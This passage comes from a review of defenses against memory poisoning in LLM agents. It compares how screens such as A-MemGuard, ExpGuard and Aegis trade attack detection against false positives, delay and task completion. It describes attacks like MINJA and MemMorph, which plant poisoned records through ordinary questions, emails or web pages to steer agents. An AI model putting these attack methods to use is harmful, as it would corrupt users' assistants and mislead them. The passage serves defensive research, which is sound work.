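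An attack can also be hard to screen even if the attacker hasn't revised it, when its records resemble ordinary ones. *MemMorph* (2026) introduces an attack that steers an agent's choice of tools through poisoned memories written like normal notes on past experience. A separate language model that audited the memory for suspicious entries did better than a perplexity filter and a trained classifier, lowering the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the tasks.

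## What screening costs when nobody is attacking

Very little of what an ordinary agent reads and stores comes from attackers, but a screen has to process all of it, so it makes mistakes, uses tokens and adds delays even when there is no attack. Bhowmik measured some of these effects by running four defenses on attack-free conversations.

### Four defenses on ordinary conversation

The conversations came from LoCoMo, a benchmark that pairs long dialogues with questions about them. Bhowmik cut five dialogues to their first 150 turns and used 255 questions whose evidence appeared in those turns. One model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and served as both judges. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, and Bhowmik ran each condition three times.

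Two of the defenses don't use a language model. One, which Bhowmik calls "sanitization", blocks any turn that matches one of eight patterns typical of injected commands. The other blocks turns that did not come from the user. The remaining two defenses are the write-path and read-path judges described earlier.

| Defense | Calls a model | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Extra tokens | Legitimate items blocked |
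|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | No | +0.7 points (includes zero) | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Origin check | No | +0.8 points (includes zero) | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Write-path judge | Yes | +4.7 points (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) |
| Read-path judge | Yes | +0.6 points (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) |
| All four together | Yes | +4.7 points (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% | 9 turns and 101 memories |

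The origin check could not have blocked anything, because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from and the program treated every turn as the user's. In an assistant that reads email, the same rule would block everything that does not come from the user, legitimate or not.

No defense showed a detectable loss of accuracy, but the measurement was noisy. Even with nothing blocked, accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points because the agent does not extract exactly the same memories each time. Bhowmik therefore does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. The read-path judge's interval is also consistent with a real loss of up to 2.6 points.

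An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the read-path judge. GPT-4o-mini produced both the judge's verdicts and the defended agent's answers, while the undefended agent answered with Gemini. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o-mini with no defense and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The other 1.5 could not be distinguished from zero.

### Withheld memories behind a stable score

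Most of what the read-path judge did was not visible in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. The drops were somewhat concentrated in the same questions, since independent errors at a drop rate of 2.2% would have affected about 20%. The judge ruled on a memory again each time it was retrieved, so it dropped each memory it rejected 2.4 times on average.

An annotator who did not know how the agent had answered examined 50 of the dropped memories. Only two had content that justified dropping them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent had answered correctly without screening but not with it. The remaining 22 were irrelevant. The score therefore held up mainly because the agent could usually answer without the dropped memory.

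Blocking a turn on the write path also changes which memories the agent extracts from the turns that follow. In one conversation, the judge blocked one turn out of 150, and afterwards only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. With pattern matching, which blocked nothing, all of them matched.

### Tokens and delay

Bhowmik's judges add little to token use because they reply with one word and the agent already uses many tokens to extract memories from every turn. *A-MemGuard*, which writes out a line of reasoning for each retrieved record, more than doubled the clinical agent's token use. The relative increase also depends on how often the agent searches its memory. Bhowmik's agent searched for 255 questions per run, compared with 750 turns of conversation, and an assistant that searched on every message would need far more read-path verdicts.

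Bhowmik does not report delay, because the model providers' rate limits distort it. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) timed four existing screens and their own, which uses a trained predictor to score each lesson that an agent retrieves from its past tasks and a language model to rewrite those that look too risky. The table shows their timings alongside those of Liu and colleagues, with the undefended agent's time subtracted.

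| Screen | Added seconds per task, Chen, Pan and colleagues | Added tokens per task, Chen, Pan and colleagues | Added seconds per task, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (small classifier) | 0.7 | 0 | – |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 1.7 | 0 | – |
| A-MemGuard | 13.2 | 2,471 | 55.0 |
| Language-model auditor | 24.3 | 4,067 | 6.0 |
| *ExpGuard* | 9.7 | 1,598 | – |
| MIND | – | – | 0.0 |

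The two papers rank A-MemGuard and the auditor in opposite orders. One likely reason is that the auditor in *ExpGuard* ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a large Anthropic model, and also rewrote what it read. Neither column can be used to predict results with other models and tasks. *ExpGuard*'s own delay varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.4 seconds, possibly because only some tasks trigger a rewrite.

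MIND's figure of zero also holds only if the agent runs on the same open model whose hidden states the detector reads. Liu and colleagues argue that their small classifier adds almost nothing to that model's work, and that the agent has to do that work anyway. An operator whose agent uses a hosted model has to run a second model for the detector.

Checks without a language model are much faster. In *Utility Under Attack*, the rule-based stages of Aegis took tens of microseconds per item, and the trained classifiers took about 200 milliseconds. The paper doesn't report the delay for its language-model judges because many of their replies came from a cache.

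Screening delays matter more when an agent retrieves memories than when it stores them. Storage can wait until after the reply, so a write-time judge need not delay the user, but a read-time judge must finish before the agent can answer. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), users expect replies to simple requests in under a second, and retrieval alone can take 200 to 500 milliseconds. Judging ten memories in parallel would shorten the wait to that of the slowest call, but it would not save any tokens.

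### How often a flag is right

Whether a flag deserves attention depends on how rare poisoned records are. If a share π of the candidates is poisoned, and a judge has detection rate *r* and false positive rate *f*, then

share of flags that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

If 1.2% of candidate records are poisoned, as in *Utility Under Attack*, then 10,000 records include 120 poisoned ones and 9,880 legitimate ones. The table applies the rates that Dong and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with their general prompt, and assumes that the model judges records as accurately as it judged their questions.

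| Data set | Poisoned records caught | Legitimate records flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (patients) | 109 | about 6,700 | 1.6% |
| eICU (drugs) | 108 | about 590 | 15% |
| Webshop (products) | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39 | about 400 | 9% |

On MIMIC-III, the judge would raise about sixty false alarms for each poisoned record it caught. On eICU, it made three errors in 50, but more than five of every six flags would still be wrong. If only 0.1% of the records were poisoned, about 1.5% of the eICU flags would be right.

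Each false positive rate comes from only 50 legitimate questions. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.3% to 16.5%, so the share of eICU flags that are correct could be as high as 46% or as low as 6%. The MIMIC-III conclusion is safer, because even the lowest rate in its 95% interval (53%) would make only 2% of flags correct.

The perfect score on Webshop is the least certain. Even with zero errors in 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, and a judge with a 1% error rate would have a 61% chance of making none. At 1%, the shop would get about 99 false flags along with its 47 real ones, and at 5% it would get nearly 500 false flags.

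A judge that catches 90% of poisoned records needs a false positive rate of about 1.1% or less for at least half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes roughly 270 legitimate items with no false positives. Bhowmik's write-path judge, at 0.4%, would meet that limit and wrongly block about 40 of the 9,880 records. But Bhowmik ran no attacks, so it is unknown how many poisoned records a judge that flags so rarely would catch.

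A stronger model does not remove the problem. Chen, Pan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and had it score retrieved lessons for risk. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless lessons, it caught 41% to 49% of the risky ones. If 1.2% of lessons were poisoned, about one flag in twenty would be correct. Opus was a baseline for the paper's own method, and a more carefully prompted judge might do better.

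### What a false flag takes away

Suppose a user tells an assistant never to book morning flights because of a medication. If the screen rejects that turn, the assistant will later book a seven o'clock flight with no error message to the user. Preferences are especially likely to be rejected because people often phrase them as standing instructions. "Always copy my accountant on invoices" has the same form as a planted rule to copy files to an outside address.

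An agent that learns from worked examples performs worse when screening removes them, as EHRAgent did without its long-term memory. In the extreme case, the trust-score run with GPT-4o-mini rejected every record and left the memory empty.

Losing a memory is usually less dangerous than believing a false one. In *Utility Under Attack*, when strict trust weights hid every record that contained an answer, the agent explicitly abstained in 96.2% of its replies, but it had instructions to abstain. An assistant booking a flight has no reason to notice that a preference is missing.

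Attack success rate does not measure how much screening hurts an agent's performance on its tasks. An agent with an empty memory cannot retrieve a poisoned record, so it scores 0%. Chen, Pan and colleagues varied *ExpGuard*'s threshold on three benchmarks. At a threshold of zero, the system withheld every retrieved lesson. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of its tasks. Under attack with no defense, it did better with its poisoned memory, completing between 18.5% and 43.7%.

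A threshold of zero was best for preventing attacks, but the agent completed the most tasks at thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093. In that range, it completed 64% to 67% of its tasks, and 13% to 19% of attacks succeeded.

Screens for ordinary prompt injection cause the same loss. Bhowmik notes that on AgentDojo, with no attack present, false positives from one detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

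### After a flag

Rejecting the record is the simplest response and the hardest to undo. *Utility Under Attack* loaded 124,462 ordinary exchanges into Aegis, and the screen refused 109 of them as suspected password leaks. All 109 were conversations about software deployment that contained password-like strings. None held the answer to a test question, so accuracy did not change. The average loss of 0.09% is a poor estimate for a user who discusses server settings every day, because all the refusals were of that kind of conversation.

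Quarantine keeps the record but withholds it from the agent until somebody reviews it. At half a minute per flag, reviewing the 700 or so flags in the eICU example would take about six hours, and the 6,800 on MIMIC-III about 57. A reviewer who finds that 98% of flags are false may well start approving records without reading them. Storing the record with a warning label avoids the review, but agents in Kwon's tests ignored such labels.

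Asking the user can settle facts that no judge can check from the text, such as the date of a sister's wedding. Neither Bhowmik nor Chen, Pan and colleagues tested this option, so how often it would interrupt users has to be inferred from how often their screens fire. The write-path judge in Bhowmik's test would have interrupted the user once in 250 turns, which seems tolerable, but the read-path judge would have done so on about one question in seven. With a shared memory the method can fail outright, because in MINJA the user who would be asked is the attacker. Users may also not know the answer, as when a clinician is asked whether the hospital merged two patients' files.

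The remaining choice is to repair the record. When a lesson's predicted risk exceeds the threshold, *ExpGuard* has a language model rewrite it using the current task and the lesson's history. The system then scores the new version and withholds the lesson if its predicted risk is still too high after a fixed number of attempts. Under three attacks on three benchmarks, the agent completed 60% to 71% of its tasks with *ExpGuard* and 54% to 65% with A-MemGuard, which drops records instead of rewriting them.

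One comparison in the same tests suggests that rewriting preserves useful content. When Chen, Pan and colleagues corrupted lessons directly on MemoryArena, one of the benchmarks, the rewriting auditor let through slightly more attacks than A-MemGuard (21.5% against 19.8%), yet the agent completed more tasks (57.8% against 54.2%). Under the other two attacks, A-MemGuard did better on both measures. The paper's ablations remove parts of the predictor but keep the repair step, so they do not show how much repair adds over withholding the same lessons. All the completion rates come from agents under attack, so they do not show how much useful content the rewriting would remove from a memory that nobody had poisoned.

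## How closely the experiments resemble deployed assistants

An assistant in daily use collects legitimate records long before anyone attacks it, and a poisoned record competes with them for the few places in the prompt. Most memory-injection experiments start with an empty or nearly empty memory. Two studies varied the number of earlier records, and their results seem to conflict.

### How full the memory is

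Dong and colleagues reran MINJA on three victim-target pairs per data set, varying the number of ordinary questions that other users asked alongside the 15 attack questions. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Data set | 25 ordinary questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (patients) | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU (drugs) | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Webshop (products) | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

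Each figure covers 90 victim questions, so successful attacks on MIMIC-III fell from 62 to 28. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and much the same for every patient, so legitimate records about other patients can be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. In eICU questions, the drug name and dose make up a larger part of the text, which probably keeps the poisoned records near the top of the retrieval results.

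Even the fullest of these stores held a large share of poisoned records. EHRAgent saves every run, and each attack question about a patient went through five rounds, so the attacker left about 75 records. Counting the four examples the agent started with, the attacker's records made up 42% of the store when there were 100 ordinary records and 72% when there were 25.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a version of MINJA, without their sanitizer, on a store that already held six honest records. Four were general medical questions and two were about the victim.

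| Store before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six honest records | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six honest records | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The honest records kept poison out of the prompt and gave the model correct examples to imitate. For GPT-4o-mini, what the paper calls the injection success rate fell from 100% to 26.67% when the six records were present. The paper's explanation suggests that this rate measures how often retrieval returned the poison. In the last row, if the experimenters reset the store each time, it held ten records by the end of the attack, so retrieving ten returned all of them. The attack still succeeded less often than when the store started empty, and only the honest examples in the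 prompt can explain that difference.

Much of the conflict with Dong and colleagues probably comes from the retrieval method. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues ranked records by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. For texts of lengths *m* and *n*, it obeys

|*m* − *n*| ≤ distance ≤ max(*m*, *n*).

The victim's question in their test has 68 characters, and the shorter of the two additions they print has about 100. A stored question that still carries this addition is more than 100 character edits from the victim's question. Any honest question of up to 100 characters is closer, even if it is about a different patient and subject, so six honest records can easily fill the three places. Embedding search does not penalize length this way. Dong and colleagues found MINJA stable across six embedding models but did not test edit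 distance.

The clinical test also stopped the attack early. MINJA ends with a round of clean questions, which leave the records most likely to match a victim's question. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used the first ordinary question as the test, so the poisoned records in the store still carried the added text. Two of their honest records named the victim, while none of the ordinary questions in Dong and colleagues' test did. A store with honest records about the victim is the better model for a patient whom staff ask about every day, but not for a new patient.

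The low rates also come from one victim-target pair and one question, which the experimenters attacked with fifty wordings. In Dong and colleagues' main experiment on MIMIC-III, attack success ranged from 43.3% to 76.7% across nine pairs under identical conditions. The number of trials is also unclear, because 6.67% of 50 runs is not a whole number. The figure would fit one success in 15, in which case the true rate could be as high as about 32%. That is still well below 62%, so the protective effect is probably real, but its size could be quite different for another patient.

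Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very difficult in a hospital whose memory store holds millions of records. Size alone wouldn't have that effect, because only records that resemble the victim's question compete to be retrieved. In *Utility Under Attack*, poisoned records worded like the question ranked first every time among about 250 genuine exchanges.

Some assistants load their memory without searching it, so records don't compete to be retrieved. HERMES, one of the agents that Dash and colleagues attacked, copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Once a poisoned record was in the store, it influenced a later response in 64.7% of cases on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. HERMES also condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text, so few legitimate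 records can accumulate alongside a poisoned one.

An operator could retrieve fewer records to keep out poisoned ones, but the right number depends on the task. In *Utility Under Attack*, accuracy on questions that span several sessions fell from 74.2% to 61.3% when the agent retrieved 50 records instead of 15, with no attacker present. Retrieving more helped Dong and colleagues' exam agent, where poisoning lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 11.1 points with two retrieved examples and by 4.4 points with eight.

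### Whether users share one memory

MINJA works only if one user's records reach another user. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by citing agent frameworks that share one memory among all users so that the agent can learn from more worked examples. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues give the same reason for letting doctors and nurses share EHRAgent's memory. In a hospital, though, the attacker would have to be a staff member or someone with a staff login, a much smaller group than the "any user" in Dong and colleagues' abstract.

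Their example from a consumer product is weaker. They write that ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" enables all users to share their saved memories. The setting's name and the title of another OpenAI help page they cite, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, suggest that it instead allows OpenAI to train models on conversations. Training a later model on conversations does not put one customer's saved memory in another customer's prompt, and MINJA depends on the agent retrieving the stored record, so the example probably doesn't show a shared store.

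Other systems, such as Aegis Memory, let the developer choose whether an agent writes a record to a private, shared or global scope. Aegis Memory's language-model screen runs on every record written to the shared or global scope, even one from a trusted channel. Karunanidhi stored the test conversations in the private scope, so the results don't show how well the screen protects a shared store.

Both agents that Dash and colleagues tested remember things for one person, and OpenClaw's developer describes it as "your own personal AI assistant". An attacker reaches such an agent through a web page, an email or a file. The detection rates from Dash and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues and *When Agents Remember Too Much* are therefore more relevant to a personal assistant than GPT-4o's 97% on MINJA's clinical questions, which is more relevant to a company whose staff share an agent.

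For assistants that keep each user's memory separate, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. An intruder logged in as the victim can poison the memory with ordinary questions, but can already read the victim's conversations and use any tools the assistant controls. Memory injection would add a lasting effect, since the poisoned records would remain after the victim changed the password. Dong and colleagues also argue that several cooperating attackers could get around a limit on the number of questions per user. In their own experiment with two attackers, however, the second succeeded less often.

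### The setups side by side

The table covers studies in which a language model, or a detector built on one, screened content for an agent's memory. It leaves out *MemForm*, whose agent condenses its experience into one policy and keeps no individual records. The fifth column covers attacks that researchers revised to get past the language model itself. The last column shows whether they measured the agent's behavior while the screen was running.

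| Study | How the poison arrives | Memory or test set | Judge or detector model (year of release) | Attack revised against the model | Legitimate items | Behavior measured with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary questions, shared store | 15 attack and 50 ordinary questions per pair (fewer for exams) | GPT-4o (2024) | No | 50 questions per data set | No |
| *A-MemGuard* | Direct insertion or ordinary questions | Assumes that poison is a small share | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | No | Accuracy without an attack | Yes |
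| Tian and colleagues | One message to the agent | One poisoned page among ordinary ones | Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) | No | Ordinary pages | Yes |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Ordinary questions, shared store | 101 attack questions | GPT-4o-mini (2024), Gemini-2.0-Flash (2025) | No | No ordinary traffic | No |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Several coordinated records | Batches of four records | Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), Mistral-7B (2023) | No, only against the metadata check | 30 clean batches per test cell | No |
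| Dash and colleagues | Web pages, emails, files | Incoming texts, no store | Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | No | Generated texts | No |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, scanner | A document | 900 documents, no store | Gemma-4, Qwen-3.6 (2026), GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | No | Clean documents | No |
| Leong | Forged documents | Three documents, two malicious | Qwen2.5 (2024) | No | Hardly any | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Messages from users, tools or agents | Small store, three records retrieved | Qwen3-8B (2025) | No | Accuracy without an attack | Yes |
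| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | Email or calendar invitation | Five memory systems | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) and two older models | No | 32 emails and events | Yes |
| *Utility Under Attack* | Untrusted channel | About 250 records per question, 1.2% poison | GPT-4o-mini (2024), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | No | About 1,800 texts and 124,462 exchanges | Accuracy only |
| Louck | Untrusted text that loses its label | 81 laundered attacks | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | In part | 27 actions | Yes |
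| Liu and colleagues | Direct insertion or ordinary questions | Five records per step | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | No | Not reported | Wrong answers only |
| Bhowmik | No attacker | 150 turns from each of five dialogues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | No attack | 2,250 turns | No attack |
| Chen, Pan and colleagues | Corrupted lessons | Lessons from three benchmarks | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | No | Harmless lessons | Yes |

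Five of these studies ran an attack but did not measure what the agent did with the language-model sanitizer in place. Only Louck's study combines defense-aware attacks with legitimate actions and a measure of the agent's behavior, but its set of legitimate actions is small.

Karunanidhi's tests most closely resemble a long-used personal memory. In the first experiment, every untrusted record was a planted falsehood, so the trust label identified the false records perfectly. In a variant with a more realistic mix of records, Karunanidhi also labeled a fifth of the irrelevant genuine exchanges as untrusted, which made about 94% of the untrusted records harmless. The stronger trust weighting still raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi notes that this gain is an upper bound, because the weighting also removed irrelevant exchanges that would have distracted the model.

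For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues put the poisoned text next to the user's request with a label and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. A real assistant would fetch the text through a tool, perhaps without such a warning, so the attack might succeed more often in deployment than in their tests. They ran both agents on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and note that other models may behave differently.

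At least nine of the fifteen studies used a judge or detector from 2024. Even recent papers use small or older models for the baseline. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, an October 2026 paper on repairing poisoned memory, uses GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to clean the retrieved records, with much the same instructions as *A-MemGuard*'s Auditor. Results from such models may understate what a current frontier model could detect.

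The test by Chen, Pan and colleagues appears to be the only one with a judge released in the second half of 2026. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic introduced in September, according to Reuters. The test used one prompt on research benchmarks, and it covered agents that learn lessons from past tasks, not assistants that remember facts about a user. No published test seems to have used a judge that recent on a personal assistant's memory.

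The agents have also changed, which affects what a test should count. Leong recorded an injection whenever an agent called its tool for saving facts. Agents running on two GPT-5.6 variants and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the tool but did not store the attacker's address, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored a security alert instead. Counting only the calls would make these runs look like successful injections. A screen that blocked the alert would remove a useful warning.

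### Poisoning in released products

Security researchers have reported memory poisoning in products as well as in test agents. Dash and colleagues cite three such reports:

- Rehberger (2025), in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on Google's assistant;
- Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 (2025), in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications;
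- the Microsoft Defender Security Research Team (2026), in *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit*, on what Microsoft calls AI recommendation poisoning.

The first two come from groups that look for vulnerabilities, so they are evidence that an attack on a real product is possible, but not that criminals use it. Microsoft's title suggests a commercial motive. That fits the experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues, where some of the planted memories gave the user a false brand preference. A memory like "The user prefers this brand" is hard to screen for, because people often tell assistants such things and a wrong one does no visible damage.

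Incident reports also can't supply a detection rate, because they describe only attacks that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many poisoned records went unnoticed or how many attempts a filter stopped. A vendor could estimate the rate by planting known poisoned records in test accounts and counting how many its screen blocks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published this rate, or the share of legitimate memories that their systems refuse.

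Makers of separate memory tools have published some numbers. Karunanidhi's results for Aegis Memory include unfavorable ones, such as the 360 false statements that all passed. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, by Zorz, reports a recall of 92.5% at 59 microseconds per check for an open-source screen from OWASP, a software security organization. The screen runs on every read and write. At that speed it almost certainly doesn't call a large language model for each check, so the result is little evidence about language-model judges. Zorz also doesn't give a false positive rate with it.

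The speed of 59 microseconds per check does not match the delay of 1.7 seconds per task that Chen, Pan and colleagues measured for the same tool, which would amount to nearly 29,000 checks. They may have run it in a different configuration or included other work in the timing. An operator would have to measure both the delay and the recall on the assistant's own traffic.
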